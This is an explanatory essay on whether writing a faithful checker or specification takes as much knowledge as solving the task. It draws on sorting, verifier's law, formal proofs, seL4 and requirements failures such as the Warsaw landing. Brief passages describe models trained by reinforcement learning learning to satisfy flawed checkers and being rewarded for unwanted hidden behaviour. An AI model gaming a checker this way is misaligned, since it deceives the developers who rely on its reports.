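# Is writing a faithful checker as hard as solving the task?

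## What it takes to find an answer, check it, and write the checker

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer to a task, such as the answer key to an arithmetic exam or the tests a programmer runs on new code. Many artificial intelligence systems combine a checker with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text of its own. The model generates answers, often many of them, and the checker discards those that fail. The people who build such systems count on checking being easier than solving. Sceptics reply that checking is easy only once somebody has written a checker that accepts the right answers and no others, and that writing one takes most of the knowledge needed to do the task.

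The dispute matters for AI because developers also train models on checkers' verdicts. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model rewarded for passing a checker learns to satisfy it even where the checker is wrong. Language models also increasingly write the test suites, answer keys and reward functions that define a correct answer for other systems, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

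### A checker for sorting

The acceptable set of a task is all the answers that the people who set the task would accept on full inspection. If the task is to put the numbers 3, 1, 2 in ascending order, the acceptable set has one member, the list 1, 2, 3. If the task is to name a prime number below ten, the set has four members: 2, 3, 5 and 7.

A programmer's first attempt at a sorting checker might test only that no item in the output is larger than the one after it. That checker passes 1, 2, 3 or an empty list, whatever the input was. If the output doesn't contain the same items as the input, this is a false accept, a wrong answer that the checker passes. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington course slide, has a one-line program that would pass every time without sorting anything. It ignores the input and writes 1, 2, 3 and so on into the list.

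The second condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the checker didn't compare counts, a careless program given 2, 1, 2 could return 1, 2 and pass, because every value in the input still appears in the output. A given collection of numbers has only one ascending arrangement, so any output that meets both conditions must be the correct one. The checker now accepts every correct output and rejects all others, which makes it faithful. In practice, people also call a checker faithful when it is close enough for their purposes.

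A checker can also fail a right answer, which is called a false reject. Suppose the programmer mistakenly types "smaller than the next item" instead of "no larger than the next item". For the input 2, 1, 2, the right output is 1, 2, 2, but the checker fails it because the first 2 is not smaller than the second.

Chen and colleagues express the same ideas with sets. V is the set of all candidate answers, S* is the set of acceptable answers within V, and Ŝ is the set of answers that a particular checker accepts. False accepts are the answers in Ŝ but not in S*, and false rejects are the answers in S* but not in Ŝ. A checker is perfectly faithful when Ŝ = S*. For the input 3, 1, 2, S* contains one list, while the order-only checker's Ŝ contains every ascending list. This checker never rejects a right answer, so a programmer who tests it only on right answers will not notice the fault.

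The two conditions, that the output is in order and has the same items as the input, form a specification, which states what any acceptable answer must satisfy but not how to produce one. A checker built on a specification can be faithful for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the task is to sort customer records by surname. The people who set it may want customers who share a surname to stay in their earlier order, a requirement that programmers call stability. The two-condition checker would then accept some outputs that those people would reject. According to the University of Washington slide, a specification for stable sorting is even more complicated.

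Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever tells them whether an observed output is right. Under William Howden's 1981 definition, quoted on the testing site DevelopSense, an oracle may consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal requirements. For a sorting program, it could be a handwritten table that pairs 3, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 3, which covers only the inputs somebody has worked out in advance, or it could be the two conditions, which cover every list. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem", and note that without an automated oracle a human has to decide. Oracles can also be wrong. Cem Kaner, who teaches testing, separates the "miss" (a false accept) from the "false alarm" (a false reject) in *The Oracle Problem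 and the Teaching of Software Testing*, and for that reason he defines an oracle only as a tool that helps the tester decide.

When a task calls for an action in the world, the checker may need a simulator, a program that predicts what an action would do so that planners can try it without carrying it out. For example, a simulator might predict how a loaded lorry will take a bend. With a pass condition such as "no wheel leaves the road", it becomes a checker for driving plans, but any errors in its predictions carry over to the checker.

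### Four costs

"Checking" can mean running a checker, writing one, or showing that it is faithful, and these take different amounts of work. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, puts a million numbers in order with at most about 19 million comparisons. Checking the result takes just under a million comparisons to confirm the order, plus one pass through each of the input and output lists to count the items. A programmer can write the checker in a few minutes and reuse it for every later list. Showing that the checker is faithful takes the short argument about ascending arrangements given above.

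Even a checker for sorting can end up containing a solver. The easiest way to test whether the output has the same items as the input is to sort both lists and compare them, which puts a complete solution to the task inside the checker. Counting how often each item appears in each list avoids this, but the programmer has to think of it.

People who call checking easier than solving are usually comparing the work of finding an answer with the work of running a check. In his post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. He also gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. Wei adds that people can widen the gap by preparing beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can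 mark a competition problem at once, and a good set of test cases does the same for code. That preparation is the work of writing the checker. For an answer key, it includes solving the problem, and the saving comes from marking many attempts against the same key.

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, makes the comparison between finding an answer and running a checker precise. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Sorting is in P. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a housing officer who must pick 100 of 400 students for a dormitory without choosing both students from any pair on the Dean's list. Checking a proposed hundred against the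 list is easy, but there are more ways to choose a hundred students than atoms in the known universe, and nobody knows a method that is sure to find a good choice in reasonable time. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* explains that every problem in P is also in NP, because solving a problem is one way to check an answer to it. Most computer scientists believe that the reverse is false. Nobody had published a proof either way by late November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. The proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month concern an algebraic relative of the question and leave P versus NP itself open.

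In the dormitory problem, the Dean's list is given with the task and is correct by definition. If the Dean forgot a pair who cannot stand each other, the mathematics does not change, but a checker using the list could accept a group that includes both students, which would be a false accept. The sceptics' claim is about the work of compiling the list and finding out whether it is right.

A mathematical result of November 2026 involved all four kinds of work, in very different amounts. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had worked on the proof with the company's model Claude. Finding a proof had taken mathematicians 167 years. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every logical step. Checking it was quick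 by comparison. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within about a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. That account includes little of the work of writing the checker, because programmers and mathematicians had built Lean and its library, Mathlib, over many years and for many other proofs.

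Checking that the formal statement was faithful took separate work. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as the journalist Binayak Dasgupta explains in the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anybody can write down a complicated formula and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, but a proof of that formula would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. For Alpöge's proof, experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that his theorem was exactly that statement.

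The software that checks the steps can also have bugs. Lean has had bugs that let through proofs that 0 = 1, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He still bet that this proof would stand, partly because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof. Two of the checkers the volunteers ran are safer in this respect, because there is a formal argument, which takes set theory as given, that no false proof can get past them. Establishing faithfulness was practical here because the statement of the hypothesis is short, however long its proof, and specialists agree on what it means. Many other tasks lack these advantages.

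### Sorting job applicants

If the sorting task asks for job applicants in order of suitability instead of numbers in order of size, a computer can still confirm that the output lists the same people as the input, each of them once. The checker also has to compare neighbours in the list. Everyone agrees that 2 is smaller than 3, but for applicants someone has to supply a rule that takes any two people and returns the more suitable one.

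Suppose a company had such a rule, and that it gave consistent results. Checking a ranking of twenty applicants would take 19 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, while producing the ranking by merge sort with the same rule would take at most 69. Checking would therefore take fewer comparisons than solving, but anyone who could write the checker could also write the solver, because the rule is the only hard part of either program. The example supports both sides of the dispute, one on the number of comparisons and the other on the knowledge needed to write each program.

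The company could settle for a simple rule, such as "more years of experience ranks higher", which would take two lines of code and run instantly. But it would pass a ranking that puts a veteran with a record of negligence at the top, and fail one that puts a gifted newcomer there. Adding rules for references, qualifications and gaps in employment would remove some errors of each kind and probably introduce others. A simulator would have to predict how each applicant would perform in the job, which is what the company is trying to find out.

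An experienced recruiter might still spot a misplaced candidate in a finished ranking within a minute, but that does not give the company a checker it can run without her. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal setup, between judging whether one given answer belongs to the acceptable set and producing an artefact that accepts every answer in that set and nothing else. A person or a model may be good at the first task and poor at the second.

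Showing that the checker is faithful is harder still. The natural test is to compare its verdicts with the hiring panel's, but panel members disagree and may have no settled view on some pairs of applicants, so the boundary of the acceptable set is uncertain. Job performance would be a firmer standard, but it is known only months later and only for the people the company hired. If the checker wrongly places a strong applicant at the bottom, there is no record of the mistake.

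## The case that checking is easier than solving

It is hard to write a good checker for ranking job applicants. Optimists reply that good checkers already exist for many other tasks and could be written for many more. Wei makes this argument about training AI systems. Others argue from working life, where people constantly judge work they could not have done themselves, or from engineering, where a solver can provide evidence that makes its answer quick to check.

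### Verifier's law

In his July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei compares the time it takes to solve a task with the time it takes to check a solution. He puts sudoku near the easy-to-check end, along with the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. He also includes BrowseComp, a set of questions that can take visits to hundreds of websites to answer. Each question lists conditions that the answer must meet, so anyone with a candidate answer can search for it directly and see if it meets them. In the middle he puts a 900-digit sum and some data-processing programs. Checking these programs is slow because following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. At the hard-to-check end he puts a new diet and an essay full of factual claims, which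 may take longer to fact-check than to write.

The Instagram example is weaker than the others. A layperson can see that photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or can handle a million people logging in at once, and the engineers are responsible for those things too.

From these comparisons Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in his sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

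- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The verdicts follow the real quality of the solutions closely, which Wei calls low noise.
- The check can rank solutions from worse to better, so that a model earns more as it gets closer.

Wei argues that the law holds because neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each guided by a score. Quick checks that run side by side allow more adjustments in a day, and accurate, graded scores make each adjustment more useful. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to mathematical and engineering problems and keeps the ones that score best.

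As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he says a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Well-known benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so they provide little evidence that AI systems do worse on such tasks. He also offers no measure of verifiability, so "proportional" is best read as a rule of thumb.

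Speed and scale, the second and third conditions, concern the resources needed to run a checker. Agreement and low noise concern its faithfulness. None of the five conditions covers the effort of writing the checker, which is part of the preparation Wei recommends separately.

Suppose a competition problem takes a mathematician an hour to solve, and a marker with the key needs a minute per script. For sixty scripts, writing the key and marking take two hours in all, while a marker who solved the problem afresh for each script would need sixty. Developers who train models can save even more time, because they may collect thousands of attempts at each problem. They also care more about the trained model than about the answers. If the skill a model gains from practising on problems with keys carries over to new problems without them, writing the keys saves far more work than it takes.

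Preparation can also fall short. Wei's example is the request to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous Dutch players confirms some answers immediately, but a player from a minor club still has to be looked up. A checker that used only the list would wrongly reject some correct answers.

### Judging other people's work

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses everyday examples to argue that checking is easier than solving. He finds it easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to tell that a piece of software is useful to him than to program it. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Christiano thinks these cases matter because they come up wherever people want to delegate work, as they hope to do with AI.

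Christiano also claims that checking is easier than solving in the sciences. Physicists can confirm that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena far more easily than anyone could have come up with either theory. Verifying that a new quantum computer works is much easier than building one, provided the judge can run experiments on it. In theoretical computer science, his own field, he says that a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, even in areas not yet formalised. He is more careful about machine learning, where a judge usually needs more than the published paper, such as the code or an independent replication. He still thinks the claim is true for philosophy and forecasting, but concedes that the evidence is less objective and that other people's intuitions differ. This is one experienced person's testimony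 about a handful of fields, and he gives no measurements of how long solving or checking takes.

Christiano claims that checking is easier than solving, but critics sometimes read him as claiming something stronger. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano believes verification is "easy" in some general sense, which would make delegation viable almost everywhere. Christiano rejects that reading. He says a refrigerator may have faults that no buyer notices, but this is a reason not to buy one only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults.

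Wentworth replies to the everyday examples that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that under the same penalty for mistakes, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. His answer shows that Wentworth's objection raises the standard for the reviewer but not for the author, though it doesn't establish that reviewing would still be easier if both had to be perfect. Christiano thinks delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, and that a client who cannot judge a borderline piece of work can send it back.

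Wentworth and Christiano come closest to agreeing about security. Wentworth says that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure, and Christiano accepts this for arbitrary programs. The person checking has to search the whole program, because an attacker could have hidden a flaw anywhere in it. But Christiano says that once somebody claims to have found a flaw, confirming the claim is usually easy, and if nobody can follow the claimant's reasoning, the claimant can prove the point by breaking in. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike makes a similar proposal in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code written by a language model, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can tell much more easily whether it is real.

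Wentworth doubts that people can always judge such a claim. He says juries are unreliable even though lawyers point out the holes in each other's arguments. For software, he suggests looking for hard cases in contests where programmers write deliberately unreadable code. Christiano replies that he has looked at entries to the similar Underhanded C contest, where contestants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and that laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out. Unlike in a trial, anyone can settle a disagreement about code by running it. A confirmed bug shows that the code is faulty, but if the second model reports nothing, the code may be sound or the model may have missed something. Leike's method therefore gives better grounds for rejecting work than for accepting it.

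### Certificates

A solver can often supply a certificate with its answer, meaning extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check. The mathematician John Cook collects examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the program that does so can also produce a certificate that another computer verifies quickly. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate that no better solution exists, so a phone can confirm what a powerful computer found.

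A small example shows how an optimality certificate works. Suppose a baker earns 3 pounds on a cake and 2 pounds on a loaf. The oven holds four items, and there is enough sugar for two cakes. A program proposes two cakes and two loaves, which earn 10 pounds. To show that no plan earns more, the program also supplies two numbers, 2 for the oven limit and 1 for the sugar limit. If x is the number of cakes and y the number of loaves, the limits are x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2. Multiplying each limit by its number and adding the results gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10. The left side is what the baker earns, so no plan can earn more than 10 pounds.

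The baker can check this without knowing how the program found the plan or the two numbers, and the method works the same way for thousands of products. But if the baker forgot to mention that flour is short, the plan will fail even though the certificate passes.

Computer engineers use the same idea to run software they do not trust. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier sends a program with a proof that it meets its specification, and the client's computer checks the proof before running the program. Engineers can also check the output of a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, without trusting the compiler itself. Proving that a compiler never makes a mistake is a large undertaking, so with translation validation, engineers instead check each translation separately, to confirm that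 the compiled code does nothing the source code would not allow.

Lampson also describes a faster version of the sorting check, because he thinks fully comparing the items in the input and output takes too much computation. The checker can turn each item into a scrambled number, called a hash, combine each list's hashes in a way that does not depend on their order, and compare the two results. Different lists could give the same result by chance, so this version has a small risk of accepting a wrong output.

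### A ten-year search and a six-hour check

A proof about sorting networks gives figures for how much work several of these tasks take. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the values in two positions if they are in the wrong order. In 1964 Robert Floyd found a network that sorts any nine values with 25 comparisons. Confirming that it works is easy, because a network that sorts every list of nine zeros and ones will sort any nine values, and there are only 512 such lists. Showing that 24 comparisons are never enough is much harder, since there are about 2.2 × 10³⁷ candidate networks to rule out.

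*Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2014) proved by computer that no network with fewer than 25 comparisons sorts nine inputs. The program built networks one comparison at a time. It could discard a partial network B if, after some relabelling of the positions, every output of another network A of the same size was also an output of B. B was then unnecessary, because if it could be completed into a sorting network, A could be completed with the same number of comparisons. Finding a suitable relabelling could mean trying all 362,880 arrangements of nine positions, and the program had to do this for vast numbers of pairs of networks. Confirming a relabelling takes one pass through at most 512 outputs.

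The program therefore wrote the two networks and the relabelling to a log each time it discarded a network. The search took almost 13 days on 288 processor threads, or about ten years on one thread. The log held about 70 million entries and filled 27 gigabytes. Codish and colleagues then wrote a second program, in Java, that rebuilt the argument from the log without searching. This program took just over 6 hours, less than a ten-thousandth of the computing time of the search.

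But nobody had proved that the Java program was correct. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, point out that it never checked that the relabellings in the log used each position exactly once. They wrote a new checker in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and proved that its conclusions hold whatever the log contains, because it skips any entry it cannot confirm. They also found minor gaps in the original handwritten proofs. Their checker was far slower than the Java program. It took about a day to confirm the result for eight inputs, roughly as long as the original search had taken, and they estimated that nine inputs would need 20 years.

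Within months, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp had cut the time for nine inputs to 163.8 hours, just under a week. They explain in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) that much of the gain came from rearranging the log into the order the checker would need. The program that rearranged it did not have to be trusted, since the checker still confirmed every entry. Each improvement took them about a day, while formalising the theory had taken three months.

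The computing times are strong evidence for the optimists, since even the slower, proven checker needed only about one five-hundredth of the time the search took. The evidence is more mixed on how much knowledge checking requires. To write the checker, the researchers had to understand why a network can be discarded, the same insight that had made the search possible. A general proof checker such as Lean doesn't need the theory built in, because the solver puts it into the proof. Lean's checker contains no number theory, yet it could check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. But in 2015 Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp thought it unthinkable to load a log as large as theirs into Coq itself, so they had to build the theory into their own checker.

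### What has to be true

A few lines are enough to state the complete criterion for a right answer in the sudoku, the bakery and the sorting network. Lampson says this is normal in software, where a specification is usually much smaller and clearer than the code. For example, users of a file system see a file as a sequence of bytes that they can read, write or change in length. The specification leaves out the disk blocks, caches and crash recovery that the programmers have to deal with. But Lampson also warns that writing a complete and correct specification in English is surprisingly hard, and that designers often cannot tell what the specification should be until they see how it affects the code and the customers.

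Christiano's examples need competent people who can recognise good work soon enough to act on it, but they don't need a written criterion. Someone trying out a program can do this, whereas someone who hears about a new diet has to wait years for the results. Human judgment of this kind is slow and covers one piece of work at a time, so it fails Wei's conditions of speed and scale. It suits a manager reading a report they delegated to an employee or an AI system. But a developer who wants to train a model on a million attempts needs someone to write a procedure that gives an expert's verdicts without the expert.

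## The case that a faithful checker needs the solver's knowledge

A checker that gives an expert's verdicts without the expert must contain the knowledge the expert would use to reach them. Sceptics think this knowledge is most of what the task requires, so writing the checker saves little or no work. Much of their evidence comes from software, where programmers have long argued about whether a precise specification is easier to write than the program.

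### Specifications that read like code

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Some of their advocates expect engineers to become managers who write specifications and leave the coding to agents. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues against this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her blog Haskell for all. She thinks the advocates wrongly believe that a specification is simpler than the code it describes and that writing one is more thoughtful work than coding.

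Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, a program that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invites users to have an agent build it in any programming language. She finds that much of the specification is code in another form. It lists the fields of a database one by one and gives the start-up routine almost as a programmer would type it. It also includes a formula that a programmer could copy straight into the program. The formula sets the wait before retrying a failed job at 10 seconds and doubles it after each further failure, up to five minutes.

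Gonzalez concludes that anyone who makes a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program ends up writing code, or something very like it. She quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make life simpler. He thought mathematics had advanced only when people gave up describing everything in words and designed formal symbols.

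She also followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a sample job, creating an empty code repository. She also cites YAML, a common format for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a set of tests, yet she says the vast majority of programs that read YAML do not follow it fully.

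On the second misconception, Gonzalez agrees that writing a specification can make people think harder about a project, but says this doesn't happen when they write one to save time. She describes one part of Symphony's document as a collection of "specification-shaped" sentences with no sense of the whole, and suspects that a model wrote it.

Some of Gonzalez's evidence also supports the view that checking is easier than solving. Symphony's specification is much simpler than OpenAI's own code for the program if judged by length, at about one-sixth the size. Her failed build was one attempt by one agent in one language, and it doesn't show whether the document lacked something or the agent made mistakes. YAML is a better example for this view, because anyone can run the tests and see where a program falls short, even though most solvers have not fully managed the task. Gonzalez is arguing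 against the hope that specifications will replace programming, but a document can expose wrong programs even if agents often fail to write a correct one from it.

### One specification, many programs

Hillel Wayne (2026) argues in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that a detailed specification does not necessarily turn into code. He says that a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that satisfy it, and that any one implementation is a member of that set. If more than one program satisfies the specification, the specification and the code are different things.

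Wayne's example is a businesswoman who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. A phone app, a website or a command typed into a terminal would all meet this request, and she would probably dislike many of them. If she adds that she wants a text box on a website, fewer programs qualify. Wayne calls this refining the specification. The programmer still has to choose how to display the answer and whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, which for 100 miles gives 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometres. If she would be happy with any of these choices, her specification is sufficient, although it leaves many details open.

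A sufficient specification is not necessarily a faithful checker. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a specification is sufficient when every program it accepts (the set Ŝ) is also one she would accept on full inspection (the set S*). A faithful checker must also accept every program in S*. Suppose she would have liked a phone app just as much. Her specification still gets her a program she likes, but a checker built on it would reject the app, which is a false reject. This does her no harm if she only wants one converter, but a developer who used the same checker to train a model would be penalising right answers.

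Wayne also assumes that the programmer acts in good faith. In a footnote he rules out a converter that secretly mines cryptocurrency, because nobody could reasonably think the customer wanted that. People can usually rely on good faith when they hire a programmer, but not when they train a model by reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for any program that passes the checker. Whoever writes the checker then has to think of unwanted extra behavior and test for it, which requires knowing a good deal about how programs misbehave.

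Wayne accepts part of Gonzalez's argument. He thinks programmers would still have work even if machines could turn any specification into code, because other people seem unable to express what they want in a formal language. He mentions Cucumber, a failed attempt to get business people to write formal specifications. He disagrees with Gonzalez about whether this skilled work is the same as writing the program.

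### A library with no code

In *All You Need is Specs?* (2026), the developer Drew Breunig describes an experiment testing how much a specification can leave open. A software library is a package of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own programs. Breunig's library, whenwords, has five functions that convert between computer timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". It contains no code, only a specification of about 500 lines, 125 tests and a short prompt. The prompt tells a coding agent to read the specification, write the functions in the user's chosen language and keep running the tests until they all pass.

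Breunig tried this in Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and reports that Claude succeeded in one attempt every time. He also produced a version in Excel formulas, which took more effort. In *A Software Library with No Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it astonishing how far coding agents can get with good tests that don't depend on one programming language.

The specification could leave the language and the internal design to the agent, but it had to include the conventions. For example, somebody has to decide whether an event 90 minutes ago happened "1 hour ago" or "2 hours ago", and programming skill can't settle that. Spelling out such conventions takes space, and five functions of this kind would probably fit into a few hundred lines of Python, so the specification may be no shorter than one version of the program. But Breunig can reuse it for every other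 language.

Breunig's result shows that agents can satisfy this specification, but not that the specification is faithful. An agent succeeded if it passed the 125 tests that came with the library, and he doesn't report an independent search for wrong outputs.

Breunig himself says he would not build on a database that existed only as a specification. He notes that SQLite, a widely used database, has 51,445 tests, about 400 times as many as his library. Although detailed public standards exist for web browsers, he would still want a browser that many people had used on strange websites and badly written pages, and whose developers had recorded each fix in the code. Those fixes hold knowledge about the web that the standards leave out. The writer of a faithful checker would need much of that knowledge to test for the same faults.

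### The work of writing a formal specification

John Wentworth, who argued with Christiano about delegation, imagines that a contractor sends him a large piece of code, and he wants to know whether it does what he needs and has no security holes. In principle, he could answer both questions with formal verification, which uses software to help prove that a program meets a specification written in a logical language. In practice, he says, stating what he wants in such a language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and he thinks this is the basic reason so few programmers use these methods. He also expects a security expert to distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

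Wentworth offers no measurements, but some are available from the seL4 project. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and shares it among other programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues described how they had proved that its code meets a formal specification. The code was about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The specification was about 4,900 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and the proof was about 200,000 lines.

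The specification was therefore more than half as long as the code, but it took much less time to produce. The team estimated that it took about four person-months, roughly 15 per cent of the 2.2 or so person-years spent designing and coding the kernel. The true saving is probably smaller, because the people who wrote the specification could draw on what the team had learnt from designing the kernel. Proving that the code met the specification took far longer, at about 20 person-years. A checker that only runs tests doesn't need this proof, but it also doesn't provide the same certainty.

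The specification also left real decisions open. For example, under it the kernel could run any ready program next, whereas the C code followed a stricter rule based on priorities. This fits Wayne's idea of a set of programs, since kernels with different scheduling rules could all have met the specification. But so could a kernel that always passed over the same ready program, which its users would consider a fault.

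Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, thinks most programs need far less than this. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (Communications of the ACM), he estimates that a couple of sentences can adequately specify 95 per cent of the code programmers write. He reserves formal specifications for difficult cases, such as programs that run on many computers at once, and had written only about half a dozen for his own code in a dozen years.

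Lamport's view of programming gives the sceptics some support. He says that the hard part of writing code is often working out what it should do, and that coding is easy after that. If so, the specification contains the hardest part of the work, even though it is shorter than the program. Lamport also doubts that a list of tests makes a good specification, because it is hard to deduce from the list how the program should behave in every other situation.

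### Wheels on a wet runway

The seL4 team assumed that the hardware, among other things, worked correctly. That is a fairly safe assumption because engineers design computers to match their manuals. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that the rest of the world isn't guaranteed to match a description in this way. When people want a program to bring about something in the world, meeting its specification will achieve that only if certain facts about the world are true.

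Michael Jackson developed this idea with the computer scientist Pamela Zave, and they set it out in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues. Their central formula is:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, the condition the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification of what the program must do with the signals it can receive and send. K is knowledge about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together.

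The standard example is the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus that landed in Warsaw during a thunderstorm in September 1993. Reverse thrust, which slows a plane by directing its engines' exhaust forwards, is catastrophic in the air, so the plane's computers blocked it until they detected a landing. They did not detect this one until nine seconds after touchdown, and in that time the brakes did not work either. The plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two people died. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, the inquiry found that the braking software had worked exactly as specified.

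Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, reduce the case to four statements:

- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses.
- K1: the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning.
- K2: the wheels are turning exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.

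If S, K1 and K2 are all true, then R is true. Reverse thrust is available when there are pulses, there are pulses when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn when the plane is on the runway. But on a wet runway a plane can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning. K2 is then false. With the wheels still, there are no pulses, so the pilot has no reverse thrust even though the plane is on the runway.

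A checker built on S alone would accept this software however many tests it ran. To notice the problem, a tester would have to question K2, which takes knowledge of tyres and wet runways.

The actual system was more complicated, but the simplified version still shows where the error was. According to a discussion published by the University of Bielefeld, the braking system also required enough weight on the wheels, and the final report named the logic as a contributory factor. Mellor, a participant, pointed out that engineers could have changed either the software or the load needed to trigger the switch on the landing gear.

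Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, describe three remedies for an argument that fails in this way: strengthen the specification, make stronger assumptions about the world or weaken the requirement. They illustrate the second with a railway crossing whose gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to start lowering the gate when the train is 200 metres away, which is enough if the gate takes ten seconds and no train is faster than 20 metres per second. A train at 30 metres per second would arrive in under seven seconds, while the gate was still moving. Godfrey and colleagues then ask whether a car already on the tracks would have time to get off, which the requirement doesn't cover.

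Writing a faithful checker can require knowledge that seems unrelated to the task. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* considers a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, assuming that the driver wants to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so a driver who turned it on while parked on a hill could release the brake. Whoever writes a faithful checker for the handbrake has to know that the air conditioning affects engine speed.

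A similar gap contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. According to Jackson, a light in the control room was supposed to show whether a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. The operators therefore thought the valve was shut when it was open.

Jackson writes in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that there is good reason to think most failures in software development have causes other than a program breaking its formal specification. This is an experienced engineer's judgment, and he gives no count. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, concludes that checking whether requirements are complete and feasible depends heavily on knowledge of the field.

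But Jackson's account also gives the optimists a reply. He says that a good specification lets programmers work without knowing anything about the environment, and he uses a lift as an example. When the car is rising, a sensor switches on 8.25 inches below each floor. After the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. The specification can therefore require the program to switch off the motor when the sensor at the requested floor comes on, and the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. The programmer can follow this rule without knowing either measurement, although the person who writes it needs both.

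In this case the writer of the specification and the programmer need different knowledge. Someone can write a checker that tests the program against the rule about the sensor without knowing how to write lift software. The sceptics' claim fits better when one solver, such as an AI system, has to do everything from the customer's request to the working lift. That solver needs the measurements, and so does a checker that examines only the solver's program. A person could check the lift without the measurements by riding in it to see whether it stops level with the floor. When a real trial would be dangerous or slow, as with a landing plane, the knowledge has to go into the checker or a simulator.

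### When stating the problem is part of solving it

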